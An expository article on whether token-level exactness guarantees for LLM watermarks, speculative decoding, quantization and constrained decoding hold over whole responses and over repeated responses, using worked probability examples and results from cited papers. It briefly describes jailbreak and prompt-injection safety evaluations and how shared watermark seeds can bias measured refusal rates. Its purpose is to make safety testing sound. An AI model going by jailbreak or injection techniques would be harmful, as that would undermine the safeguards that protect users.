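# When exact token probabilities fail to preserve a language model's behaviour over whole responses

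## How a language model samples text and what an exactness guarantee promises

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Companies that run these models often alter this procedure. They may mark the text so that they can recognise it later, speed up sampling with a smaller model, store the network's numbers at lower precision, or forbid certain tokens so that the output fits a format. Developers describe several of these changes as exact, lossless or unbiased, meaning roughly that the text comes out as it would have without the change.

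Most exactness guarantees cover a single token, or an average over the secret keys that the provider might have chosen. People who test a model for safety look at many complete answers. A guarantee about one token carries over to complete answers only in some cases, and identifying those cases requires a little probability theory.

### From scores to a whole response

The *context* is the prompt plus all the tokens produced so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the model draws "all", it appends the word to the context and computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. This repeats until the model draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. In this process, called *autoregressive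 sampling*, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

Real vocabularies are much larger, on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes. The network doesn't output probabilities directly either. It outputs one real number per token, a score or *logit* $z_v$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Most systems also include a setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, which divides every score first:

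$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at that setting, which are odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, raising the likelier token's probability to 0.94. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, giving 2 to 1, and lowers that probability to 0.67. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model almost always picks its top token, and as $\tau$ grows, the probabilities of all tokens approach equality. Picking the top token every time is called *greedy decoding*. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw.

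Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, point out that all these settings amount to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. An exactness guarantee compares a modified system with the *reference model*, which is the model with ordinary random sampling at whatever settings the provider has chosen. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for computing bounds on the probability of a model's outputs, likewise notes that its bounds apply to the distribution that the decoding settings define. A provider who tests at temperature 0 and serves customers at temperature 1 has changed the distribution before adding any watermark or speed-up, and no exactness guarantee covers that change.

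To get the probability of a longer stretch of text, multiply. In the textbook example the model continues with "all the" with probability 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. In general, for a prompt $c$ and a response with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

This is the *product rule*. If the last token is the end token, the product also includes the probability that the response stops there. Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, so a different early choice changes every later factor.

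Any particular long response is very improbable. If a model gave each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.9, that exact response would turn up only about once in 38,000 tries. So testers ask instead about *events*, which are sets of responses that share a property, such as all the responses that count as refusals. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its responses. That sum can be large even though every term is tiny, so a model can refuse 95% of the time and hardly ever use the same words twice.

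### Random numbers and seeds

One standard way to draw a token is to lay the tokens end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, each covering a stretch as long as its probability, then pick a random number $u$ in that interval and output the token whose stretch contains it. In the textbook example, "all" covers 0 to 0.44, "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, "your" covers 0.77 to 0.92 and "that" covers the rest. If $u$ is 0.61, the model outputs "the".

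A true random number comes from a physical process that nobody can predict in practice, such as electronic noise. Software mostly uses *pseudorandom* numbers instead. An algorithm called a generator computes a stream of these numbers from a starting number, the *seed*. The stream looks random, but the same seed always produces the same stream. This is harmless in ordinary sampling. The generator starts once and keeps running, so each token gets a fresh number, and with a good generator nobody could tell these numbers from independent random ones.

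Watermarks use seeds differently: the provider computes a new seed at every step from a secret *watermark key* and some local information. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. In the paper's experiments, the seed depends on the key and the four most recent tokens. Anyone with the key can later recompute the seeds for a text and check whether the tokens match them more closely than chance would explain. But when the same four tokens recur under the same key, the seed repeats too. This is called a *key collision*, and it makes draws that should be independent depend on each other.

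Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, give an extreme example. Suppose the correct output is a run of fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, but the watermark uses the same random seed at every step. Each flip is still fair when averaged over the possible seeds, because half of them give 0 and half give 1. But every sequence is either all zeros or all ones. Someone who checked one position at a time, with a new seed for each check, would not detect the problem.

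### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Some methods change the probabilities, and then the size of the change matters. In a simplified example, a model is choosing the first token of its reply to a harmful request, and the only options are "Sorry" and "Sure". The reference model, $P$, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while a modified system, $Q$, gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

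$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1+0.1) = 0.1.$$

Total variation distance also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event, which is the more useful definition for safety work. If two distributions over whole responses are 0.01 apart in total variation, their rates of refusals, harmful answers, and anything else that one can judge from a single response each differ by at most one percentage point.

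The total variation distance can be small even when the probability of a rare token changes by a large factor. Suppose "Sure" had a probability of 0.0001 in the reference model and has 0.001 in the modified system. The distance is only 0.0009, yet the unwanted token has become ten times as common. For a model that answers millions of requests, that tenfold increase could easily matter more than the small distance.

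The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it) looks at ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037.$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value, here to about 0.044, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. It is infinite if $Q$ gives probability zero to a token that $P$ sometimes produces, because the ratio then has a zero denominator.

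The KL divergence is convenient for language models because, unlike total variation distance, it adds up along a response. Aboulalaâ states the rule in the setting of training. The divergence between two distributions over whole sequences is the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between their next-token probabilities, with the average taken over the contexts that $P$ produces.

### Four families of methods and their claims

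An *unbiased watermark* uses a key to influence which token the model produces, so that anyone holding the key can detect the text statistically. Hu and colleagues claim that a suitable implementation does this "without affecting the output probability distribution". "Unbiased" means that the next-token probabilities, averaged over random keys, equal the reference model's. Dathathri and colleagues use the term "non-distortionary" and note that researchers have used it and its variants for several distinct properties, some about a single token and some about one or more whole texts.

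Speculative decoding saves time by having a small *draft model* propose a few tokens, which the large *target model*, whose output the provider wants, checks in parallel and accepts or replaces. Leviathan and colleagues claim that, with any draft model, the output has the same distribution as it would from the target model alone. Some later versions use *relaxed verification*, which accepts more draft tokens to gain speed but loses that guarantee. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* that Google reports using speculative decoding in several products, including the AI Overviews in its search engine, and that the main software packages for serving models support it.

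Quantization saves memory by rounding the network's numbers to fewer bits, for example from 16 to 8 or 4, which loses information. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, say that quantization inevitably alters the output distribution. They offer instead a compression format that makes a model about 30% smaller and keeps its outputs identical to the last bit. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, make a bolder claim for quantization, reporting "absolute quality neutrality" when they shrink the model's working memory of earlier tokens to 3.5 bits per channel. They also call one of their quantizers unbiased, but they claim this only for inner products, which are multiply-and-add steps inside the network, and not for token probabilities.

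Steering and constraining both change the scores just before a token is drawn. A steering rule raises or lowers the scores of some tokens, while a constraint rules tokens out, for instance to keep the output valid computer code. In *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the decoder replaces the score of each forbidden token with minus infinity, softmax turns that into a probability of zero, and any completed output obeys the required grammar. This guarantee is about the output's form, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise restricts its own guarantees to what the decoder can emit, "not what the model prefers".

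The same terms can describe different guarantees. "Lossless" compression of a model's weights means that the network outputs the same numbers, so the same seed should give the same text. "Lossless" speculative decoding means that the text is sampled from the same probabilities, though any given run may produce different words. An "unbiased" watermark preserves those probabilities on average over keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time.

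### What safety tests look at

None of these promises is stated in terms of refusals or harmful answers, which are what safety tests count. For their study of speculative decoding, Zhang and colleagues compiled 200 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model past its safety rules, and used a second language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that conflict with the model's assigned task, and included longer, more realistic tasks. A jailbreak test scores each response as a whole, so a reply that begins with an apology and then explains how to do the harmful thing counts as a failure, even if its first token was appropriate.

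Testers also need many independent responses to estimate a rate reliably. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability 0.001 per attempt. In 1,000 independent attempts, the answer will appear at least once with a probability of about 63%. If all 1,000 attempts instead share the same randomness, they produce the same text. Averaged over that shared randomness, the rate per attempt is still 0.001, but the chance of seeing the answer even once is also only 0.001. A tester who saw no dangerous answer and mistook these attempts for independent ones would be far too confident that the answer is rare.

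Suppose a system gives every next token the reference model's probabilities, whether exactly, on average over keys, or with a small error. When can we conclude that it will refuse as often as the model that was tested, and that it will behave the same way over a task thousands of tokens long?

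## Guarantees for one token, one response and many responses

Correct next-token probabilities give correct probabilities for whole responses if the random numbers used at different steps are independent. This follows by induction, and the same argument covers any number of responses.

### Three levels and their names

A watermark's sampling rule takes two inputs, the reference model's next-token probabilities $p$ and a seed $r$, and outputs a token $S(p,r)$. Some rules also make random choices of their own. The *per-token guarantee* is that, for any probabilities $p$ and any token $v$,

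$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\Pr(S(p,r)=v)\big] = p(v),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over all possible seeds, each equally likely. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper about a watermark from Meta, point out that this is a property of the sampling rule alone. It leaves open where the seeds come from and whether any of them repeat.

The *single-response guarantee* is about a complete response $y$ to a prompt $c$. Let $Q_k(y\mid c)$ be the probability that the system produces $y$ when the watermark key is $k$. The guarantee is that, for every prompt and response,

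$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[Q_k(y\mid c)\big] = P(y\mid c).$$

The average now runs over keys, because the key determines the seeds at all steps together.

For the *multi-response guarantee*, take $n$ prompts and one response to each. The provider picks a key once and keeps it for all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_k\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n} Q_k(y_i\mid c_i)\Big] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i\mid c_i).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of getting these responses in $n$ independent draws from the reference model. (If the system keeps a record of earlier responses, the later factors on the left also depend on that record.)

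The guarantee for many responses implies the guarantee for one response, which implies the guarantee for one token. If the joint probabilities of many responses are right, then so is the probability of any one of them, since we can ignore the rest. And if every response to every prompt has the right probability, then so does every token, since we can treat any context as a prompt and look only at the first token of the response.

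Three groups of researchers have separately named these levels. Dathathri and colleagues use single-token, single-sequence and multi-sequence non-distortion. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, call a watermark step-wise, weakly or strongly distortion-free. Hu and colleagues call a sampling rule with the per-token guarantee unbiased. For the other two levels they use *n-shot undetectable*, where $n$ is the number of responses, so the guarantee for a single response is one-shot. *BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the $n$-shot definition for a watermark that also carries a hidden message.

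The papers use similar names for these guarantees but define the one for many responses differently. Wu and colleagues require the equation to hold for any number of responses, while the other two groups fix the number in advance. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues cleared the record of used contexts before each batch, so their guarantee applied only within each batch. Dathathri and colleagues describe a version of their method that checks against the last $K$ responses. With $K=2$, the first and third responses can still share seeds.

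Hu and colleagues also use the same prompt for all $n$ responses, which is too narrow for some applications. A software agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task and paste earlier outputs into later prompts. A definition that allows different prompts covers this case, because we can apply it separately to each possible transcript.

Wu and colleagues use "watermark key" to mean the provider's secret combined with the local information, and this combination determines the seed. The key collisions they describe can therefore occur even when the provider has only one secret and never changes it.

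On its own, the term "distortion-free" could mean a guarantee for one token, one response or many responses. Sander and colleagues define it as the per-token guarantee. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) uses the term alongside a claim about many responses, that successive calls are jointly indistinguishable from ordinary calls to the model as long as the system never reuses an element of its key sequence.

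These guarantees matter for widely used chatbots. Milis, Sander and colleagues note in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) that the watermarks in production are non-distortionary. Google runs SynthID-Text in Gemini with the single-response guarantee. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this configuration somewhat reduces the variety between responses. Anthropic is using a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). OpenAI describes its approach to text watermarking in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026).

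### From exact tokens to exact responses

Suppose that a sampling rule has the per-token guarantee and that the seed at each step, $r_t$, is uniformly random even given all the tokens so far. Let $Q(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ be the probability that the system's response begins with these $t$ tokens, leaving the prompt out of the notation. The claim is that $Q(w_1,\dots,w_t)=P(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ for every $t$.

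Before the first step neither system has produced anything, so both probabilities are 1. Now suppose that the claim holds for the first $t-1$ tokens. Let $p_t$ be the reference model's next-token probabilities after those tokens. Then

$$Q(w_1,\dots,w_t)=Q(w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\;\sum_r \Pr(r_t=r\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\,\Pr(S(p_t,r)=w_t).$$

The first factor equals $P(w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ by assumption. In the sum, we need independence to replace $\Pr(r_t=r\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ with the uniform probability $\Pr(r)$. The sum is then the average in the per-token guarantee, which equals $p_t(w_t)$. Multiplying the two factors gives $P(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ by the product rule, so the claim also holds for $t$ tokens. If the sampling rule uses additional randomness, that must also be independent of the past.

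Since the end token is a token like any other, the proof covers complete responses of any length. Every response has exactly its reference probability, and so does every event, including refusals and harmful answers. The total variation distance is therefore zero at any length. This requires the per-token probabilities to be exact, because small errors can accumulate over a long response.

The proof extends to many responses by continuing the induction past the end of the first one. The second response begins with a new prompt, but the argument at each step is the same, provided that each seed is also independent of everything in the earlier responses. Wu and colleagues prove that if no key collision occurs, a sampling rule with the per-token guarantee also has the guarantees for one response and for many responses.

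But a watermark computes its seeds instead of drawing them at random. The proof can still apply if choosing a key amounts to filling a table with independent random entries, one for every possible run of recent tokens. When the recent tokens form a run that hasn't come up before, the tokens so far carry no information about the next seed. Averaging over keys therefore matches averaging over seeds when every run is new, as Milis and colleagues note. Real systems use pseudorandom functions instead of such a table, so their guarantee holds against any test that is feasible to run, but it isn't mathematically exact.

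### Two coins and one seed

A two-token version of the shared-seed coin flips example shows where the proof fails. Each token should be heads or tails with probability 1/2, whatever came before. The system takes a seed $u$, uniformly random between 0 and 1, and outputs heads if $u$ is below 0.5 and tails otherwise. With a new seed for each token, the four possible responses each have probability 1/4.

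Now suppose both tokens use the same $u$. If $u$ is below 0.5, the response is two heads, and otherwise it is two tails. Each token is still heads half the time, but two heads occur with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, and mixed responses never occur.

The induction fails at the second token. At the start, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the first token is heads, $u$ must be below 0.5, so it is no longer uniform between 0 and 1, and the rule outputs heads again with certainty. $\Pr(r_t=r\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ therefore differs from $\Pr(r)$, and replacing the first with the second is invalid.

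The per-token guarantee still holds here because it applies to a fresh seed, and after "heads" a fresh seed gives "tails" half the time. The only reason "tails" never follows "heads" is that the system reuses the seed that produced "heads".

The two systems have the same *marginal* distributions (the probabilities of each token considered separately) but different *joint* distributions (the probabilities of combinations of tokens). The total variation distance between the joint distributions is 1/2. The event "both tokens match" attains this distance, since its probability is 1 in one system and 1/2 in the other. The expected number of heads is 1 in both systems, so comparing the average number of heads would not reveal the difference.

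Sander and colleagues describe the single-response guarantee as one about the joint distribution and "not just the per-token marginals". The marginals are correct in the coin example, but they can be wrong in a language model, because later probabilities depend on earlier tokens. Suppose the first token is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the second should be heads with probability 0.5 after heads and 0.9 after tails. With independent seeds, the second token is heads 70% of the time overall. With a shared seed, it is heads whenever $u$ is below 0.9, which is 90% of the time, even though the rule is exact in each context.

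Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.1 and, having started, includes the dangerous detail with probability 0.1. The reference model then produces the detail in 1% of responses. If the same seed decides both steps, the rate depends on which part of the interval from 0 to 1 is assigned to each token. The detail appears in 10% of responses if both tokens occupy the top tenth, and never appears if one occupies the top tenth and the other the bottom tenth. In both cases, each token still has the correct probability, given the preceding text, when sampled with a fresh seed.

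The problem also occurs when the seed only partly determines the token. Feng and colleagues split the vocabulary into two halves and use a pseudorandom coin flip to choose which half to make more likely. If the flip is fair, the two possible adjustments cancel out on average. If the system reuses a flip, the tokens it produced the first time are evidence of which way the coin landed, so the second adjustment no longer averages out.

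### The average over keys and the key in use

All the guarantees above hold on average over random seeds or keys, but in practice, according to Milis and colleagues, the key is a fixed secret that the sampler and the detector share. Users and anyone who tests the finished product see the system's behaviour under that one key.

The difference is clearest for the *Gumbel-max* watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented in 2022. The system uses the seed to compute a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It then outputs the token with the largest value of $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the token's probability in the reference model. Nothing else is random, so the same key and prompt always give the same text.

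Averaged over seeds, this rule picks each token $v$ with probability exactly $p_v$. Sander and colleagues reproduce the proof. The token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$ also has the smallest $-\ln(R_v)/p_v$. If $R_v$ is uniformly random, $-\ln(R_v)/p_v$ behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, at an average rate of $p_v$ per unit of time. When several such alarms are running, the chance that a given one goes off first is its rate divided by the total rate. The rates are probabilities and sum to 1, so that chance is $p_v$.

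Suppose a reference model starts its reply to a prompt with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the seed gives $R=0.5$ for "Sorry" and $R=0.95$ for "Sure". The scores are then $0.5^{1/0.9}\approx 0.46$ for "Sorry" and $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$ for "Sure", so the system picks "Sure". As long as the provider keeps this key, the system will start its reply to this prompt with "Sure" every time.

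Other sampling rules leave more to chance once the seed is fixed:

- TextSeal has two keys and picks one of them at random at each step, then applies Gumbel-max.
- One of the rules of Hu and colleagues, called γ-reweight, uses the seed to shuffle the tokens along the interval from 0 to 1. It discards whatever lies in the lower half and doubles the rest.
- SynthID-Text holds a tournament. In a single round, the system draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and the seed assigns each token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties broken at random.

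For the same choice between "Sorry" and "Sure", these definitions give the following probabilities of "Sure":

| Sampling rule | Probability of "Sure" once the seed is fixed | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1 for 10% of seeds, 0 for 90% | 0.1 |
| TextSeal, with both keys equally likely | 1 for 1% of seed pairs, 0.5 for 18%, 0 for 81% | 0.1 |
| γ-reweight | 0.2 for half the seeds, 0 for the other half | 0.1 |
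| Tournament with one round | 0.19 for 25% of seeds, 0.1 for 50%, 0.01 for 25% | 0.1 |

All four have the per-token guarantee, but none can match the reference model for every seed, because a detector would then have no difference to detect. SynthID-Text's experiments generally used 30 rounds with new scores in each, which makes the probabilities vary more from seed to seed than in the last row.

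Hu and colleagues show that the single-response guarantee preserves the expected value of any score that depends on one response, such as a quality rating or whether the model refused. But this expected value is again an average over keys, so a tester can't rely on it to predict the refusal rate under the provider's key, which may be higher or lower.

The effect of a fixed watermark key on a test depends on how many responses the tester samples per prompt. Suppose a reference model begins 10% of its responses to each of 200 prompts with "Sure". The measured rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points with one response per prompt, and 0.3 points with 50 independent responses per prompt. Under Gumbel-max with a fixed key, all 50 responses to a prompt begin with the same word, so the error relative to the reference model stays at 2.1 points. The 10,000 responses then give only as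 much information about that rate as 200 independent ones. Sampling one response per prompt works equally well with or without the watermark, as long as different prompts lead to different seeds.

Speculative decoding on its own uses no key. If its random numbers are fresh, the system that users get does not differ from the average system.

### What observers can detect

A provider can change the key between runs and compare the results, but an outsider has to look for signs in the text. Hu and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with a toy service that should return a random bit but always returns its key, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A user can't detect the fault from a single answer, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it should be. After two or three identical answers, the user might start to suspect that the bit isn't random. This is the same problem as in the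 coin example, but with two responses instead of two tokens.

The same authors suggest prompts that would expose a language model whose watermark keeps no record of the contexts it has used. One is a request for a random bit. Under either of their sampling rules, the same seed always gives the same result when 0 and 1 are equally likely, so repeating the request returns the same bit each time. This repetition violates the multi-response guarantee, even though any single answer looks normal.

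Another prompt asks for a sequence of random bits with five dots between every two digits. In the experiments, the seed depends on the five most recent tokens. If each dot is one token, every digit after the first follows the same five tokens, so all these digits are the same. A single response is enough to arouse suspicion because the repetition occurs within it.

A real model's own probabilities are rarely so simple. Showing that the pattern comes from the watermark then requires many samples, and ideally a comparison with the reference model. The observations have to match the level in question:

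| Level and its other names | Promise | Conditions that secure it | Observations that can reveal a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Per-token** (single-token non-distortion; step-wise distortion-free; unbiased reweighting) | In any given context, the next token has the reference model's probabilities, averaged over seeds | The sampling rule is exact on average, and the seed is uniformly random | Many draws of the next token in one context, with a new seed for each draw |
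| **Single-response** (single-sequence non-distortion; weakly distortion-free; one-shot undetectable) | A whole response has the reference model's probability, averaged over keys | The per-token guarantee, and no repeated seed within the response | Combinations of tokens within a response, over many responses with a new key for each |
| **Multi-response** (multi-sequence non-distortion; strongly distortion-free; *n*-shot undetectable) | A set of responses has the joint probability of independent draws, averaged over keys | The per-token guarantee, and no repeated seed anywhere in the set | Comparisons between responses under the same key, such as how often two answers to one prompt are identical |

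## Repeated contexts within one watermarked response

A watermark keeps the single-response guarantee only if it never uses the same seed twice in a response. Most watermarks compute the seed from the last few tokens, so a repeated phrase produces the same seed again. The harm depends on how much randomness the sampling rule retains once the seed is fixed.

### Three sampling rules with three words

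A model is writing restaurant reviews. After "The soup was", it gives "hot" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "salty" 0.2.

Gumbel-max outputs the word with the largest $R^{1/p}$, where $R$ is the number that the seed gives to that word. By the waiting-time argument above, it picks "salty" for exactly 20% of seeds. With any one of those seeds, it picks "salty" every time. (The name comes from an equivalent form of the rule, which adds random noise with a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and takes the largest sum.)

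In SynthID-Text's tournament, the seed gives each word a score of 0 or 1, and the system draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. Let $q$ be the total probability of the words that score 1. A word that scores 0 can win only if both candidates score 0, so its probability falls from $p$ to $p(1-q)$. The probability of a word that scores 1 rises to $p(2-q)$. If only "cold" scores 1, the new probabilities are 0.35 for "hot", 0.51 for "cold" and 0.14 for "salty". With the opposite scores, they are 0.65, 0.09 and 0.26. The two cases average to the model's original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every set of scores has an equally likely opposite, and each pair averages out in the same way, so the round is unbiased.

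The next round uses new scores and starts from the winners of the previous one, so it also leaves the average unchanged. A literal tournament with 30 rounds would need $2^{30}$ candidates, over a billion, but applying the two formulas once per round gives the same probabilities.

Permute-reweight, which appeared above as γ-reweight, shuffles the words along the interval from 0 to 1 and keeps only the upper half, doubled. Three words have six possible orders, and each order has a reverse:

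| Order | Hot, cold, salty | Reverse order | Hot, cold, salty |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, cold, salty | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | salty, cold, hot | 1, 0, 0 |
| hot, salty, cold | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | cold, salty, hot | 1, 0, 0 |
| cold, hot, salty | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | salty, hot, cold | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |

Each row averages to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 because reversing the order swaps the half the rule keeps with the half it discards.

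All three rules are therefore unbiased for one token, but they differ in what happens when a seed comes back. For the soup example, the probability that two draws give the same word is:

| Sampling rule | Probability of the same word twice |
|---|---|
| Any of the three, with independent seeds | 0.38 |
| Tournament with 1 round, same seed | 0.43 |
| Permute-reweight, same seed | 0.68 |
| Tournament with 30 rounds, same seed | at least 0.81 |
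| Gumbel-max, same seed | 1 |

Only Gumbel-max is fully deterministic for a given seed. The tournament gets close after many rounds, since each round tends to move more of the probability onto a single word. (The bound of 0.81 comes from following $p(1-p)$ for each word. One round lowers its average by at least three eighths of the average squared.)

Wu and colleagues compare rules by the average total variation distance between the probabilities for a given seed and those of the reference model. They prove that this distance is $1-\sum_v p_v^2$ for Gumbel-max and that it is never larger for permute-reweight. In the soup example, it is 0.62 for Gumbel-max and 0.43 for permute-reweight.

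### How a phrase brings back its seed

The software computes a seed by hashing the last few tokens, called the *window*, together with the secret key. A hash function scrambles its input into a number that looks random. Sander and colleagues multiply each token's number by a different large prime, so that the same tokens in another order give another seed.

If the seed depended instead on the token's position in the response, it would never repeat within that response. But inserting one word near the beginning would shift all the later positions, and the detector would compute the wrong seeds for the rest of the text. With a window, a changed word spoils only the few seeds that depend on it. Longer windows repeat less often but lose more seeds to each edit. Published systems have used short windows. Dathathri and colleagues used four tokens in their watermarking experiments, and Sander and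 colleagues used three.

The network computes its probabilities from the whole context, while the seed depends only on the window. When a phrase recurs, the probabilities may have changed, but the random numbers are the same. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *SOLO* that two Gumbel-max draws using the same random numbers agree with probability at least $(1-d)/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. When $d=0.1$, this lower bound is about 82%. They prove the bound for draws in two different responses, but it also applies within one response if the second set of probabilities doesn't depend on the first draw.

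Suppose the window is three words and the model writes three reviews in one response, each containing "The soup was" followed by an adjective, with the same probabilities each time. The reference model uses the same adjective in all three with probability $0.5^3+0.3^3+0.2^3=0.16$. With Gumbel-max, all three always match. "Hot" appears three times with probability 0.5 instead of 0.125, even averaged over every possible key, so the single-response guarantee fails. Sander and colleagues write that the same token is always selected again when a window repeats, but strictly this holds only if the probabilities haven't changed much.

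### Loops

A repeated window can lead to more repeated windows. Suppose the last four tokens have occurred before, and Gumbel-max picks the same next token as it did then. The window moves forward by one token, and the new window has also occurred before. The text keeps repeating the earlier passage until the probabilities change enough for Gumbel-max to pick a different token. If the text repeats everything up to the point where the repetition began, the passage starts again. Language models often make this worse by giving a higher probability to text they have already repeated.

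The reference model can also fall into loops, but it has a new chance to leave at each uncertain token. If every token were as uncertain as the adjective in the soup example, the reference model would repeat a run of 20 tokens about once in 250 million attempts, while Gumbel-max would repeat it every time.

Sander and colleagues saw the effect in long mathematical reasoning. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to 5,000 problems at temperature 1, with up to 8,192 tokens each. They kept only solutions that finished properly, reached the correct answer and didn't contain any 100-character passage three or more times. Without a watermark, 48.0% passed. With Gumbel-max, 39.8% passed, or 409 fewer solutions, a far larger drop than chance would explain. The Gumbel-max solutions that passed were also shorter, averaging about 2,400 tokens compared with 3,300 to 3,500 for the other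 methods. They attribute both differences to repetition loops, but don't report how many solutions failed for that reason alone.

SynthID-Text with 10 rounds had a pass rate of 48.2% in the same experiment. A little remaining randomness seems enough for the model to get out of most loops, even if the probabilities of whole responses are still wrong.

### Repeated context masking

Hu and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, which Dathathri and colleagues call *repeated context masking*. The software keeps a record of the windows it has used in the current response. If the current window is new, the software applies the watermark and records the window. Otherwise, it draws the token with ordinary random numbers.

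In the three reviews, only the first adjective now carries the watermark. The other two are independent draws, so the probability that all three match returns to 0.16. Since no seed affects more than one token, the induction proof applies again and the whole response has the right probability, averaged over keys. Wu and colleagues say that watermarks using recent tokens have the single-response guarantee, but they assume the software keeps such a record.

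Skipping the watermark can introduce its own bias if the decision to skip depends on the seed's random numbers. Sander and colleagues analyse a rule that redraws the token without a watermark if the winning token's number $R$ is below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.858 and 0.142. They remove the bias by varying the threshold with the winning token's probability, so that every winning token has the same chance of a redraw. Masking avoids the bias because the decision to skip depends only on the text so far.

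Dathathri and colleagues used masking within each response in all their watermarking experiments, including those on rival methods. Their comparison of SynthID-Text with Gumbel-max therefore tests both methods with the single-response guarantee, and doesn't show how either would perform without masking. Masking across responses is also possible, but it makes the watermark harder to detect.

Masking within one response should weaken detection only slightly. A token that repeats in the same window gives the detector the same score again, which adds no evidence, and careful detectors count it only once anyway. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), which masks repeated four-token windows, similarly argues that masking removes poor positions for a watermark rather than useful signal.

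*Signature filtering* (2026), however, found that masking reduced detection on two sets of programming problems at every watermark strength tested, even with a window of eight tokens. The paper added masking to an older watermark that raises the scores of a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary and is biased even on average. On ordinary web text, detection stayed about the same or fell slightly, except at the weakest setting, where it rose from 6.1% to 7.5%. The paper's likely explanation for the drop on code is that masking removed a large share of the positions. Some of the lost evidence may not have been independent, since the unmasked test counted repeats as if they were new.

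*Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) reports experiments in which a decoder with masking still produced more repetitive and lower-quality text than other watermarked decoders. If the masking works as specified, the text can't be more repetitive than the reference model's on average over keys. The result could come from the particular keys used or from a fault in the implementation. It could also come from the comparison with other watermarked decoders, since a biased watermark can make text less repetitive than the reference model's.

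Implementations differ in whether the record includes the prompt. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, points out that the record starts empty in the reference code for SynthID-Text. A passage that the model copies from the prompt therefore counts as new and carries the watermark. Desyatirikov built a version that adds the prompt's windows to the record first, and ran a published test for the watermark on both versions. The test has the model copy a sentence from the prompt and then choose one of four words. It detected the watermark in the original version but not in the altered one, although both were watermarking text.

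Either choice preserves the single-response guarantee if the prompt is independent of the key. A prompt that quotes the model's earlier answers can repeat seeds from those answers, which an empty record won't detect. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the window length or the masking rule it uses for Claude, according to Desyatirikov.

### TextSeal's two keys

At each step, TextSeal picks one of two keys at random and applies Gumbel-max with it. It picks the second key with probability $\alpha$, which is 0.1 by default.

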